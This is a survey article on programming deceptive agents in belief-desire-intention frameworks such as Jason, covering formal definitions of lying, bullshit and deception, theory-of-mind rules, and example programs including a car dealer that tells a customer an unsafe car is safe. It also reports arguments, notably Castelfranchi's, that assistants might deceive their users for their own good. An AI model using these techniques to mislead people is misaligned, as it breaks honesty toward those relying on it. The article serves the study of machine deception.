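# Deceptive agents in belief-desire-intention and agent-oriented programming models

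## Agents programmed with beliefs, goals and plans, and what it takes for one to deceive

In multi-agent systems research, a deceptive agent is a program that holds explicit statements about the world and about another agent, and uses both to choose a message meant to leave the other agent with a false belief. Researchers have built such programs mostly on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which stores a program's beliefs, goals and committed plans as separate data that a programmer can read and edit. They build them partly because they worry about what autonomous software might come to do, and partly to understand deception itself, since programming a liar requires spelling out what a liar must know.

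The usual example is a car sale, which *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) works through with a dealer agent named Donald and a customer agent named Ivan. Ivan asks whether a certain car is safe. Donald has a stored belief that it is not, but replies that it is, and Ivan, who treats safe cars as worth buying, concludes that he should buy it. For Donald to give the false answer for a reason, and not because of a bug, the program needs a belief about the car and a desire that Ivan should end up believing he ought to buy it. It also needs a representation of Ivan's mind that includes at least "Ivan infers *buy* from *safe*", a way to send messages, and a procedure for working out which available answer would lead Ivan to the desired conclusion.

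"Believes" and "wants" have narrow technical meanings here. An agent believes a statement if the statement is in its belief base (its store of current beliefs) or follows from that base by the program's rules. It is much harder to determine whether a trained neural network has anything comparable.

### The BDI model

The model originated in philosophy. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention can't be reduced to a belief plus a desire. Someone can reasonably want both to finish a paper tonight and to go to a concert, but it would be a mistake to intend both while believing that she can't do both. Once she has settled on the concert, she stops weighing the choice, starts thinking about how to get there, and ignores invitations that would clash with it. People have limited time to think, and on Bratman's account settled plans spare them from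 deciding everything afresh.

In the early 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this picture into a formal logic and an abstract program architecture, with beliefs, desires and intentions each treated separately. They could draw on the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), a working system that Georgeff and Amy Lansky had described in 1987. Constructing plans from first principles had long been a problem in artificial intelligence because it takes a lot of computation, often too much for a system that has to react in real time. PRS avoids this problem by having the programmer write the plans in advance. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes each PRS plan as having a triggering event, which makes the plan a candidate, and a context, which must match the agent's present situation before the agent can use the plan. Several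 plans may serve the same end, and the agent picks among them as it runs.

To deceive, an ordinary BDI agent selects a plan that somebody wrote, rather than inventing a lie itself. The plan contains either a false message or a procedure for finding one. Writing plans is still largely manual. In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, Léveillé (2025) calls this work tedious and highly error-prone, and offers a tool that derives plans automatically from a logical description of the agents and their goals.

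### Agent-oriented programming and Jason

Yoav Shoham gave agent-oriented programming its name. His paper *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993) proposed it as a specialisation of object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that hold data and send each other messages. Objects can hold any kind of data, whereas Shoham's agents hold beliefs, commitments, capabilities and the like, and send messages of fixed types such as informing, requesting and promising. A table in the paper compares the two styles. It lists no constraints on what an object may do, but for agents it lists honesty and consistency as constraints a designer might impose.

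Rao's AgentSpeak (1996) boiled PRS down to a small logic-based language. Jason is an interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, written in Java and free to use; its manual presents Jason as the first full interpreter for a much improved version of the language, with communication between agents included. A Jason program consists of initial beliefs and a library of plans, and every plan has the same form:

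```
triggering_event : context <- body.
```

Here is an example that follows one of Vieira and colleagues':

```
+concert(A,V) : likes(A) <- !book_tickets(A,V).
```

The plus sign marks an addition. When the belief that artist A will play at venue V enters the belief base, and the agent also believes that it likes A, it adopts the goal (marked `!`) of booking tickets. Another plan, triggered by `+!book_tickets(A,V)`, then supplies the steps: look up the venue's number, call it, and choose seats.

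The interpreter repeats a fixed cycle. It processes one message from the agent's inbox and selects one event, such as a new belief or goal. It then collects the plans in the library whose trigger matches that event and discards those whose context does not follow from the agent's current beliefs. It chooses one of the remaining plans, which either becomes a new intention or goes on top of the intention that produced the event. Finally, it executes one step of one intention. An intention here is a stack of partly completed plans, which is a reasonable but limited version of what Bratman meant by commitment.

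Strong negation is one of Jason's additions to AgentSpeak that matter a good deal for dishonest agents. Many logic languages treat whatever they can't prove as false. Jason has that kind of negation too, written `not`, but it also has an operator `~` for statements the agent believes to be false. A seller can therefore believe that a car is safe (`safe(car1)`), believe that it is unsafe (`~safe(car1)`), or hold neither belief, in which case it does not know. With only `not`, a programmer couldn't distinguish a seller that believes the car is unsafe from one that has never looked at it, and so couldn't distinguish a liar from a bluffer.

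The other addition is the annotation, a tag in square brackets. If the seller tells the buyer that the car is safe, the buyer's belief base receives

```
safe(car1)[source(seller)]
```

The Jason documentation on annotations lists two other standard sources, `percept` for what the agent perceives in its environment and `self` for notes it makes while running its own plans. The interpreter adds these tags automatically. A belief can have several sources at once, and a plan can require particular ones. Vieira and colleagues give the example of a plan that requires two witnesses to an act of cheating, so an agent that has heard from only one can't use it. Similarly, a wary buyer could have a purchase plan that starts only on `+safe(C)[source(percept)]`, so that nothing the seller said would trigger it.

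### What happens when a message arrives

Jason's messages follow speech-act theory, the view of the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle that saying something is an act, usually one that affects the hearer's mind. Each message has a content and a label for the kind of act it is. Jason takes these labels from KQML, an agent communication language of the early 1990s. According to the Jason documentation on message types, if agent b executes `.send(a, tell, v(10))`, agent a acquires the belief `v(10)[source(b)]`. An `untell` message removes that source. If agent b executes `.send(a, askOne, v(X))`, agent a looks for a matching belief and normally replies automatically.

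Vieira and colleagues give the exact rules. When a `tell` arrives, the receiver first calls SocAcc (for "socially acceptable"), a function supplied by the programmer that takes into account the sender, message type and content. If the function returns false, the receiver discards the message. Otherwise, it adds the content to its belief base with the sender's name attached, and this addition counts as an event that can trigger plans. Adding the new belief does not remove a contrary one.

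The rule for sending is shorter. Its only requirement is that the next step of the selected intention is a send action, and its effect is to put the message in the outbox. Nothing compares the content with the sender's beliefs. The following is an ordinary Jason plan:

```
+!sell(Car) : ~safe(Car) & customer(B) <- .send(B, tell, safe(Car)).
```

The plan's context requires the seller to believe the car is unsafe, and its body has the seller tell the customer that the car is safe. The interpreter will run this plan without raising an error.

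Answering questions is different because the default is honest. In the formal rules, the receiver of a yes-or-no question replies `tell` if the content follows from its belief base and `untell` if it does not. The programmer writes no plan for this reply and so has no chance to insert a falsehood. The agent replies `untell` both when it believes the opposite and when it has no belief on the subject, whereas Sarkadi and colleagues' rule for a truthful answer allows the statement, its negation, or an admission of ignorance. To make an agent lie when asked, the programmer has to replace the default. Jason makes this easy because the Jason (2009) source code handles incoming messages with plans written in Jason itself, triggered by the goal `!kqml_received`, which the programmer can replace with others.

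### Standards that require sincerity

The published standards for agent communication are stricter on paper. In 1994 Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin defined the meaning of KQML messages by what must be true before and after each one. Before S can use `tell` to tell R that X, S must believe X, so a lie violates this precondition. S must also know that R wants to know whether S believes X. After the message, S knows that R knows that S believes X.

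The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, took the same line. FIPA (2002) defines the act *inform*, from agent $i$ to agent $j$ with content $\varphi$, by a precondition and an intended effect:

$$\text{precondition: } B_i\varphi \wedge \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi) \qquad \text{effect: } B_j\varphi$$

The sender believes $\varphi$, and does not believe that the receiver already has a view, firm or tentative, on whether $\varphi$ is true. The sender aims to make the receiver believe $\varphi$. FIPA explains the requirement that the sender believes $\varphi$ by calling the sender "sincere", and any agent that uses *inform* must use it as defined. In a footnote to the related acts *confirm* and *disconfirm*, FIPA concedes that an agent might have reason to be insincere, for instance to protect confidential information, but puts such cases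 outside the scope of the specification. By that standard, Donald's dishonest message does not count as an *inform*.

It is doubtful how much this protects anyone. Vieira and colleagues repeat an objection that Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh each raised in 1998: a condition on the sender's beliefs means little unless somebody can say what the sender believes, and nobody can do that for an arbitrary piece of software. For example, if an old database has a thin wrapper that lets it exchange FIPA messages, there is no fact about what it believes beyond what it outputs, so nobody can test whether it complies. Implementers seem to have accepted this in practice. The guide to a semantics add-on for JADE, a Java platform for agents that communicate in FIPA's language, notes that JADE itself does not explicitly take the meaning of messages into account.

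Jason imposes no sincerity condition, although it is one of the few settings where one would make sense, because AgentSpeak defines "believes" exactly. A programmer could add a check that blocks every `tell` whose content does not follow from the sender's belief base. This would stop the selling plan above, but not a seller whose programmer kept the real safety records in Java code outside the belief base. It would also allow any true statement the seller chose because it was misleading.

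### Theory of mind

To choose a statement because it misleads, an agent needs some idea of what the listener will conclude from it. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others *theory of mind*, and they describe its depth in orders. "She believes the car is safe" is a first-order attribution, "She believes that I believe the car is safe" is second-order, and the nesting can continue. Donald needs only first-order beliefs about Ivan. A seller worried about seeming dishonest needs second-order beliefs, because it cares what the buyer thinks it believes. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports an argument from human-computer interaction research that one-way, first-order models are not enough and that a machine needs at least second-order ones.

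How people do this is disputed, and Cuzzolin sets out the main positions. According to theory-theory, people hold something like a scientific theory of how minds work, and children form hypotheses about other people and test them against experience. Cuzzolin objects that storing many theories about other people would be wasteful. According to simulation theory, people use their own reasoning as a model, by imagining that they have the other person's beliefs and desires and seeing what they would do. This takes few resources, but it relies on other minds working in much the same way. Modular accounts posit a specialised mechanism in the brain.

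Sarkadi and colleagues borrow both of the main terms and make each do a smaller job. Theory-theory becomes the stock of beliefs that an agent already has about another agent's beliefs, and simulation theory becomes the process of deriving new ones when a message arrives, or might arrive. In Jason the stock is a set of ordinary beliefs with the predicate `believes`. The seller might hold

```
believes(buyer, inference(buy(car1), safe(car1)))
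```

which means that the buyer is able to infer that it should buy the car from the premise that the car is safe. Negation can go inside the predicate or outside it. A seller that holds both `~believes(buyer, safe(car1))` and `~believes(buyer, ~safe(car1))` takes the buyer to be ignorant about the car's safety. A seller with no entry either way is itself ignorant of what the buyer thinks. Strong negation earns its keep again here, since only a seller of the former kind knows that it has an opening.

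The simulating is done by rules, of which this is the central one:

```
believes(Ag,C) :- believes(Ag,inference(C,P)) & believes(Ag,P).
```

Under one rule, an agent that believes P and can infer C from P also believes C. Before replying, the seller supposes that it has answered "safe" and that the buyer has accepted the answer. The rule then yields `believes(buyer, buy(car1))`, which is what the seller wants. Supposing the answer "not safe" yields nothing useful. A second rule lets the seller work backwards from the conclusion it wants the buyer to reach to the premise the buyer lacks.

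A philosopher of mind might well object that this isn't simulation in the full sense, because the seller applies a general principle about believers to a list of facts about one of them instead of running its own decision-making on the other agent's inputs. That sounds rather like having a theory. The method does share simulation's main weakness, since it assumes the other agent reasons the way it is modelled.

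A further rule gives an agent its beliefs about what others believe, and it carries an assumption that is easy to miss:

```
believes(Ag,Prop) :- Prop[source(Ag)].
```

The buyer assumes that whoever tells it something believes it, which is a sensible simplification between honest agents. When it applies this rule to Donald's answer, it not only forms a false belief about the car but also wrongly concludes that Donald believes what he said. The annotation correctly records who sent the message, but the buyer uses it as evidence of what the sender believes.

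### Lie, bullshit, deception

The vocabulary for dishonest agents comes largely from Martin Caminada. His *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in separating the liar, who has access to the truth, from the bullshitter, who may have none. A shorter version, *Truth, Lies and BS*, formalizes a lie as an agent uttering $p$ while knowing that not-$p$. In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) applied these categories in Jason, using a dishonest car dealer as their example.

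In the Jason models, an agent lies when it tells another agent something it believes is false. For example, a seller that believes `~safe(car1)` and sends `safe(car1)` has lied. This definition replaces "knows" in Caminada's version with "believes". In the logic Caminada uses, an agent can know only what is true, so a true statement is never a lie. Under the Jason definition, a seller that wrongly believes a car is unsafe but says it is safe has lied, even though the statement is true.

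In these models, an agent bullshits when it asserts something without knowing whether it is true. For example, a seller whose belief base has no entry about `car2` answers yes when asked whether the car is safe. Frankfurt's definition is broader. He defined bullshit by the speaker's indifference to whether the statement is true, and someone who knows the facts can also be indifferent. The models use ignorance as a stand-in for indifference because a belief base records what an agent holds true or false, but not how much it cares about the truth.

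Deception is defined by its aim. In Sarkadi and colleagues' definition, the deceiver intends the interrogator (the agent that asks the questions) to believe something that the deceiver believes false, as a means to some further goal. Whether the message is true doesn't come into it. Suppose a seller believes that a car has had one owner and also that its brakes are bad, and has the buyer down as inferring good maintenance from single ownership. It mentions the one owner and nothing else. Every word it sends matches its belief base, and it is deceiving the buyer all the same. The selling plan shown earlier is the reverse case. It sends a lie, but it contains no model of the customer and no desire about what the customer should believe, so if the customer comes away misled, the definition does not count that as deception by the program. (The programmer is another matter.)

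The clause about a further goal also excludes an agent that spreads false beliefs for no other purpose, though most people would call it deceptive. And since the deceiver has to believe that what it conveys is false, the seller that bluffs about `car2` doesn't deceive the buyer about the car's safety, but it may well deceive the buyer about whether it knows if the car is safe. Caminada observes that people often talk this way to seem knowledgeable. A seller programmed with that goal would need a model of what the buyer thinks the seller knows.

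## Arguments for building deceptive agents, and the first programs that did

A deceptive agent takes more work to write than an honest one because it has to track what its listener thinks, so people need a reason to build one. In "Artificial Liars" (2000), the Italian cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi predicted that many people would want such agents. He expected software agents to deceive both people and each other, often for respectable reasons.

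### Castelfranchi's prediction

The argument is that people will delegate to agents work in which the parties' interests conflict, such as buying and selling, and will expect an agent to take its owner's side. An agent doing this work will sometimes get a better result if another party believes something false. If it has goals and a model of other agents' beliefs, it can notice this and act on it. Some agents will therefore deceive unless something removes the incentive or reliably catches those that do.

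Castelfranchi's extended abstract *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* gives examples of deception without malice. A database with secrets to protect has to give unauthorised users wrong answers, with cover stories to support them. An agent at an online auction shouldn't bid what an item is worth to the agent's owner if it might get the item for less. A personal assistant should probably deceive its user when the user's short-term preferences work against the user's interests, much as a doctor says little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

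The auction example is weaker than it looks. When bids are sealed and the winner pays its own bid, a sensible bidder offers less than its valuation, and sellers expect this. If an agent that values the item at 80 bids 40, the seller needn't conclude that the agent values it at 40, and the agent gains nothing if the seller does. This isn't deception under the definition in the Jason models, which requires an intention to create a false belief. Bargaining fits the argument better, because a buyer that falsely says 40 is its limit profits only if the seller believes it.

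Castelfranchi himself asks how to design rules that reduce the incentive to lie, and economists already had an answer for some dealings. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose an agent values the item at $v$ and the highest rival bid is $m$. If it wins, it gains $v - m$ whatever it bid, so it wants to win exactly when $v > m$, which bidding $v$ achieves. Any other bid gains it nothing extra and risks either missing a profitable purchase or buying at a loss. The Clarke tax, which Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed for software agents in a 1991 paper that Castelfranchi cites, applies the same idea to group decisions.

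So "necessarily" is too strong where somebody can set the rules, though a sale between one buyer and one seller is harder. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's valuation is private and the possible ranges overlap, no rules can, without an outside subsidy, get both sides to take part voluntarily, report honestly, and trade every time the buyer values the item more than the seller does. A fixed price removes any reason to lie about valuations, but it blocks some sales that would have benefited both sides at another price. It also doesn't prevent lies about a car's brakes, which call for inspections, guarantees or penalties.

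The database could refuse to answer instead of lying. If it refuses only when there is a secret, the user can infer from each refusal that there is one. Its designer can avoid this by having it refuse every question of that type, including the harmless ones, but that makes it less useful. Cover stories may well be the better compromise, but a designer does not have to use them. Castelfranchi's claim about the personal assistant is as much advice as prediction, and the advice is open to question. The doctor could also explain that the side effects are rare.

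A more radical objection is that computers can't lie at all. Castro (2021), in *Lying, computers and self-awareness*, describes a lying procedure that uses two Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and argues that one machine alone can't carry it out, because it would have difficulty representing its own knowledge that it is lying. One Turing machine can simulate two, however, so the argument has to depend on what self-knowledge is rather than on what a machine can compute. It also concerns a richer notion of lying than the one in the Jason models, where an agent lies if it sends a message contrary to what it believes. Castro's conclusion might matter for whether to blame a machine, but it doesn't lessen the harm to the customer who bought the unsafe car.

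### Isaac and Bridewell on robots that need to deceive

Castelfranchi argues mostly from conflicts of interest, while the philosopher Alistair Isaac and the computer scientist Will Bridewell argue from the need to get along with people. In "White Lies on Silver Tongues" (2017), they argue that social robots must be able to recognise deception and should also be able to practise it. Robots that work as guides, nurses or teammates will talk with people, who sometimes deceive. In the chapter's words, as quoted by Tech4Future, a robot that can't recognise deception would be "vulnerable to manipulation by malicious humans".

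Checking whether a claim is true isn't enough to tell whether the speaker is being deceptive. *Reasoning About Deceit*, by Bridewell and Isaac, gives the example of a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, and the wheels are bad. He may be bullshitting, and has no idea what condition they are in. Or he may be *paltering*, which means using a true statement to deceive. In that case the wheels are fine, and he mentions them to draw attention away from something else. The buyer's best next question depends on which of these the salesman is doing.

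They argue that to tell these apart, a robot needs a theory of mind, so that it can represent a speaker as believing one thing and wanting the listener to believe another. It also needs to represent *standing norms*, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant, which a program could store as ranked goals. Finally, it needs to represent *ulterior motives*, which are goals that outrank the norms, as when a salesman puts selling the car above telling the truth. A robot can't inspect a speaker's motives, so it has to infer the one that best explains the evidence. For example, if a man tells his friend "You're a great singer" and the judges at a talent show then laugh at the friend, either the man can't tell good singing from bad or he was being kind. If he otherwise shows good musical taste, kindness is the better explanation.

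This is a good case for giving robots the means to detect deception. The same representations would also let a robot deceive, but that doesn't mean it needs to. A designer could give a robot all three and still rank truthfulness above everything else. To argue that robots need to deceive, Isaac and Bridewell rely on examples in which deception does some good. Isaac gave Gizmodo the example of a murderer who demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot that can't lie can only stay silent, while one that can lie may send him the wrong way. This works if the robot has correctly identified the murderer and he doesn't already know that robots lie to people like him.

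Most of their other examples are everyday courtesies, like praising a colleague's haircut. These don't quite fit their theory, which says that deception proper occurs when an ulterior motive overrides standing norms, because politeness is itself one of those norms. On that account, the kind remark about the singing is a conflict between two norms, not deception proper. A robot could therefore tell the white lies that motivate much of the argument without acting on an ulterior motive. It would still have to say false things, so anyone who wants robots to be strictly truthful would still object.

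A program needs a theory of mind to deceive only if it has to work out what would mislead a particular listener in a situation its designer didn't foresee. A shopping site that always displays "only two left" can mislead customers without representing any of them, because its designer thought about customers in advance. Sarkadi's *Deception* (2018), however, cites Isaac and Bridewell for the claim that deception needs a theory of mind, and contrasts it with lying, which doesn't.

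### Three early programs

In the earliest of these systems, a human deceived the program. *A Cognitive Model For Exposition of Human Deception and Counterdeception* (Lambert, 1987) describes EVADE, a version of the game Battleships for the IBM PC. A human player places five ships on a grid of 20 by 20 squares and tries to keep the aircraft carrier hidden from the program, called Orange, for as long as possible. The letters CVCV mark the carrier, and CV marks a frigate disguised as a carrier. Orange scans the grid in blocks of 25 squares, but each letter in a block has only a 9 in 25 chance of reaching its short-term memory. Orange looks more closely around each letter that reaches memory for a pattern it recognises, and stores the pattern as a single item.

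If the carrier's four letters all lie in one block and reach memory independently, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-(16/25)^4$, or about 83%. A player therefore can't count on Orange missing the carrier altogether. One player did better by arranging the ships so that the carrier's letters could also pass for parts of decoys. Orange often recognised a decoy and moved on without checking other possibilities. This happened whenever it looked first in the decoy's direction. Lambert had not designed this weakness into the program, and compares it to the weight people give to first impressions.

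EVADE let players watch the inner workings of the target they were trying to trick, so they could see at which step a trick took effect. It was part of a larger attempt to catalogue the principles of deception. Lambert drew these principles from about 500 examples, and magic and confidence games were especially rich sources. The catalogue was far from complete. It already contained 56, 72 and 59 percent of the principles in three further batches that Lambert checked against it.

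In GOLEM, a system built by Castelfranchi's own group, both the deceiver and the deceived were programs. The group used it to experiment with cooperation among agents with different personalities, which delegate tasks to each other and decide whether to help. Castelfranchi, Rino Falcone and Fiorella de Rosis presented their work on deception in GOLEM at a workshop in Minneapolis in May 1998, under a title that included the phrase "how to strategically pilfer help". *The challenge of trust* (Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi 1999) summarises the work. Each agent sees only part of the world, so another agent can mislead it about the rest. Agents can also mislead each other about themselves, by lying, by bluffing through their behaviour, or by leaving another agent in ignorance.

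GOLEM agents deceive because their goals conflict with another agent's, not for the sake of deceiving. For example, an agent that would rather not do a task could hide its ability from a colleague that helps only those who can't manage alone. To predict that this would work, the agent needs a model of the colleague's personality as well as its beliefs. Unlike the later Jason definition, the GOLEM classification also includes accidental deception, in which an agent misleads another through an unforeseen effect of its actions.

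At the same workshop, Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Andrew Jones offered a logical definition of a deceitful act by agent $a$ towards agent $b$:

$$\neg B_a p \;\wedge\; E_a B_b E_a m \;\wedge\; B_a(E_a m \Rightarrow_b p)$$

$B_a$ means "$a$ believes that" and $E_a$ means "$a$ brings it about that". In words, $a$ does not believe $p$, but makes $b$ aware that $a$ has sent message $m$, and believes that $b$ will take this as sufficient evidence for $p$. The definition covers bullshit as well as lying, since $a$ only has to lack the belief that $p$. If $a$ is wrong about how much $b$ trusts it, the attempt fails.

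This treats trust as all or nothing, but a deceiver is usually unsure what its listener will accept. In *Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (2003), De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues built a simulation tool that represents agents' mental states with probabilities. They applied it to Turing's imitation game, in which one player tries to make an interrogator misidentify the players.

Some invented numbers show what probabilities add. Suppose the interrogator is evenly split between the right answer and the wrong one. A bold claim would raise its probability for the wrong answer to 0.9, but the deceiver thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that the interrogator will accept the claim. A modest claim would raise the probability to 0.8 and has a 0.9 chance of acceptance. If a rejected claim changes nothing, the expected probabilities of the wrong answer are

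$$\text{bold: } 0.3(0.9)+0.7(0.5)=0.62 \qquad \text{modest: } 0.9(0.8)+0.1(0.5)=0.77$$

The deceiver should make the modest claim. A seller that has only yes-or-no beliefs about the buyer can't make this comparison.

### A "lie" message, or a looser rule for assertions

The standard agent communication languages required a speaker to believe what it asserted, which made it difficult to write agents that lied in them. Adding a new message type, `lie`, alongside `inform` and `request` would not have solved this, because the receiver can see a message's type. A buyer that received `lie(safe(car1))` would learn that the seller believed the car was not safe.

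Sklar, Parsons and Davies, in *When is it okay to lie?* (2004), therefore kept the ordinary `assert` message and relaxed the conditions for using it. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, sets out the two versions. In this system an agent needs an argument for whatever it asserts. Let $\Sigma_i$ be what speaker $i$ knows, $CS_j$ the statements that hearer $j$ has publicly made, and $\mathcal{A}(X)$ the arguments from $X$ that survive all counterarguments. Speaker $i$ may honestly assert $p$ if it has an acceptable argument for $p$ with support $S$:

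$$(S,p)\in\mathcal{A}(\Sigma_i\cup CS_j)$$

To lie, it needs an acceptable argument against $p$, and an acceptable argument for $p$ once it adds a set of inventions, $J_i$:

$$(S,\neg p)\in\mathcal{A}(\Sigma_i\cup CS_j)\quad\text{and}\quad(S',p)\in\mathcal{A}(\Sigma_i\cup CS_j\cup J_i)$$

For example, a seller knows that a March inspection found worn brakes, so its knowledge supports "the car is not safe". If it invents a brake replacement in April, the argument from the inspection fails and the seller can argue that the car is safe. In either case, the system adds $p$ to the public record of the seller's assertions, and the record doesn't show which rule the seller used.

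Under the honest rule, a hearer could infer from an assertion that the speaker's knowledge supported it, but under the relaxed rule it can infer only that the speaker has some argument, possibly an invented one. The liar must also remember what it invented for each partner to avoid contradicting itself. This burden helps explain an order of preference that the logician Chiaki Sakama proposed for dishonest agents, which Heidenreich also reviews. Such agents should prefer the truth, then withholding information, then bullshit, and lie only as a last resort, because a lie restricts what they can say later.

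Sklar and colleagues also imagine uses for lying, such as giving a simple false argument in place of a complicated true one, or hiding a valuation in a negotiation. Heidenreich objects that their rule permits a lie without including any intention to deceive. That intention would have to come from the part of the program that chooses among permitted messages, which would need a model of the hearer. Jason's programmers don't have to choose between adding a message type and relaxing a rule, because Jason's `tell` has no sincerity condition.

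### Testing the idea on people

Micah Clark's "lying machine" (2010) was aimed at human listeners. It exploits known errors in human reasoning to build invalid but convincing arguments. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had studied such errors, and one of his best-known problems goes roughly as follows. Exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true: "if there is a king, there is an ace" and "if there is no king, there is an ace". Given that there is a king, what follows?

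Most people answer that there is an ace, but there can't be one. Since there is a king, the statement about having no king is trivially true, so the other must be false, and it is false only if there is a king without an ace. A machine with a model of this mistake can lead people from true premises to a false conclusion. In the Jason models, `inference(C,P)` records what the listener would infer, whether or not the inference is valid.

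Clark tested the machine on human subjects. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, cite the experiment as evidence that a machine with the right arguments can deceive adults. They studied whether people would accept such machines. They recruited 810 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 424 who passed the attention checks and finished. Each participant read five short stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a drug company spokesperson and a government spokesperson. The stories had six versions. The deceiver was an AI in three of them and a human in the other three, and either misled others for the participant's benefit, misled the participant for someone else's, or misled one stranger for another's. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 10.

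The table shows how many points each feature of the stories shifted the ratings, after adjusting for age, income, religiosity and other characteristics. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Rating | AI instead of human | Participant benefits, instead of a stranger | Participant is misled, instead of a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiver's conduct is permissible | 0.02 (0.18) | 0.09 (0.23) | −0.27 (0.22) |
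| Trust in the deceiver | −0.01 (0.21) | 0.06 (0.27) | −0.35 (0.25) |
| Willingness to acquire its services | 0.03 (0.21) | −0.04 (0.26) | −0.28 (0.25) |
| Responsibility of whoever benefits | −0.53 (0.19) | −0.16 (0.24) | −0.42 (0.23) |

The only statistically significant effect among these is that participants held the beneficiary about half a point less responsible when an AI did the deceiving. That small effect matters for Castelfranchi's argument because it gives people another reason to delegate deception. Otherwise, participants judged AI and human deceivers almost identically. Whether the agent worked for or against them also made no clear difference. Religiosity was a better predictor, and each extra point on an 11-point scale was associated with 0.37 points more trust. According to the text, conservatives also trusted deceivers more, but the regression shows no such association.

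Every version of the stories involved deception, so the study can't show how much trust an agent loses by deceiving, or establish that people don't mind deceptive agents. The marketing machine in the published sample story never gives false information, but profits because many people think a quarter is more than a third. People may be more forgiving of that than of a false statement about brakes. The participants weren't representative of the United States population, and they were judging hypothetical agents that had done nothing to them.

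Whether people accept a robot's lie seems to depend on the type of lie. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, reports on a later study in which participants accepted a robot's lie about the outside world that spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own capabilities. This finding fits Isaac and Bridewell's examples of kindness better than Castelfranchi's bargaining agents.

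An argument from incentives can give good reason to expect that somebody will want deceptive agents, and a working program proves that one kind of deception is possible. Neither shows how often agents will deceive in practice, or how well they would deceive targets they weren't designed for. GOLEM's deceivers faced agents from the same system, whose minds are unusually easy to model. Clark's experiment was a harder test in this respect because its targets were people.

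## A car dealer that lies: the 2018 program in Jason

In July 2018, at a workshop on trust in Stockholm, Panisson and colleagues presented a car dealer agent, written in Jason, that answers a customer's questions according to what it wants the customer to conclude. It lies about one feature of a Renault, bullshits about another, and infers that the customer will want to buy the car. The example is small enough that a reader can follow it line by line and see what a dishonest agent has to know and where it gets that knowledge.

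A lot of the knowledge comes from conversation. That December the same five researchers published a companion paper, *On the Formal Semantics of Theory of Mind in Agent Communication* (2018), about how agents can build models of each other from the messages they exchange. Most earlier work had given agents these models in advance. The companion paper's agents are a professor and his students, who are honest and cooperative, but the dealer can use the same methods to model a buyer.

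### What the dealer stores

Two facts about the dealer's belief base matter for the Renault sale. The dealer believes that the Renault is unsafe, and it has no information about whether the Renault is fast. If we add a BMW for later comparison, its beliefs about cars might read:

```
~safe(renault).
safe(bmw).
fast(bmw).
```

The dealer represents the buyer with the `believes` and `inference(c,p)` predicates already described. In `inference(c,p)`, the conclusion `c` comes first. A third predicate, `desires(ag,p)`, means that agent `ag` wants `p`.

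The dealer can represent curiosity by nesting these predicates. In their 2019 paper, Sarkadi and colleagues write `desires(a, believes(a,q))` for an agent that wants to become aware of `q`. If `q` is the proposition that the car is safe, the formula literally means that the agent wants to believe the car is safe, which differs from wanting to find out whether it is. This shorthand causes no problems as long as the dealer uses it only to track what the buyer is asking about.

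These are ordinary Jason beliefs, so a plan can use "the buyer wants to know about safety" as its trigger or context, just as it could use "the Renault is unsafe".

### How messages build the model

Under the rules in the companion paper, both sides of an exchange learn about each other's minds. The table shows what they learn from each type of message. The students in that paper answer questions with an ordinary `tell`, while the dealer answers with a `response`, which has the same effect.

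| Message | Sender's new belief about the receiver | Receiver's new belief about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| `tell` or `response`, content p | It believes p | It believes p |
| `ask`, content p | It believes that I want to know about p | It wants to know about p |
| `achieve`, content p | It desires p | It desires p |

For example, a student named Alice asks her supervisor, John, what theory of mind is, and he tells her that it is an approach to modelling others' minds. John now believes that Alice believes this definition. Alice adds it to her beliefs, with John as its source, and also believes that John believes it.

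John updates his model of Alice when he sends the message, without waiting for a reply, which the companion paper describes as more efficient. Vieira and colleagues had defined a shared belief as one that an agent holds and has also heard from the other agent, so sharing a belief took at least two messages. Under the new definition, an agent shares a belief with another if it holds the belief and its model of the other agent includes that belief. One message is enough if the agents cooperate and trust each other and the network delivers every message.

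Omitting the confirmation message matters more when one of the agents is a dealer that lies. The dealer tells the buyer that the Renault is safe and assumes, without evidence, that the buyer believes it. The buyer believes that the car is safe and that the dealer believes so too. Under the new definition, the buyer now has a shared belief with an agent that believes the opposite.

The semantics allows for uncertainty. Before an agent updates its model of another agent, it consults a function that predicts the other agent's state of mind, which the programmer has to supply, and it can label the prediction with a degree of certainty. The companion paper leaves the labels out of its examples, and the dealer program treats every prediction as certain.

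The questions an agent is asked are especially useful to it if it is dishonest. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest the rule that an agent that wants to become aware of something does not yet believe it. So when the buyer asks whether the Renault is safe, the dealer can infer that the buyer cares about safety and doesn't know whether the car is safe.

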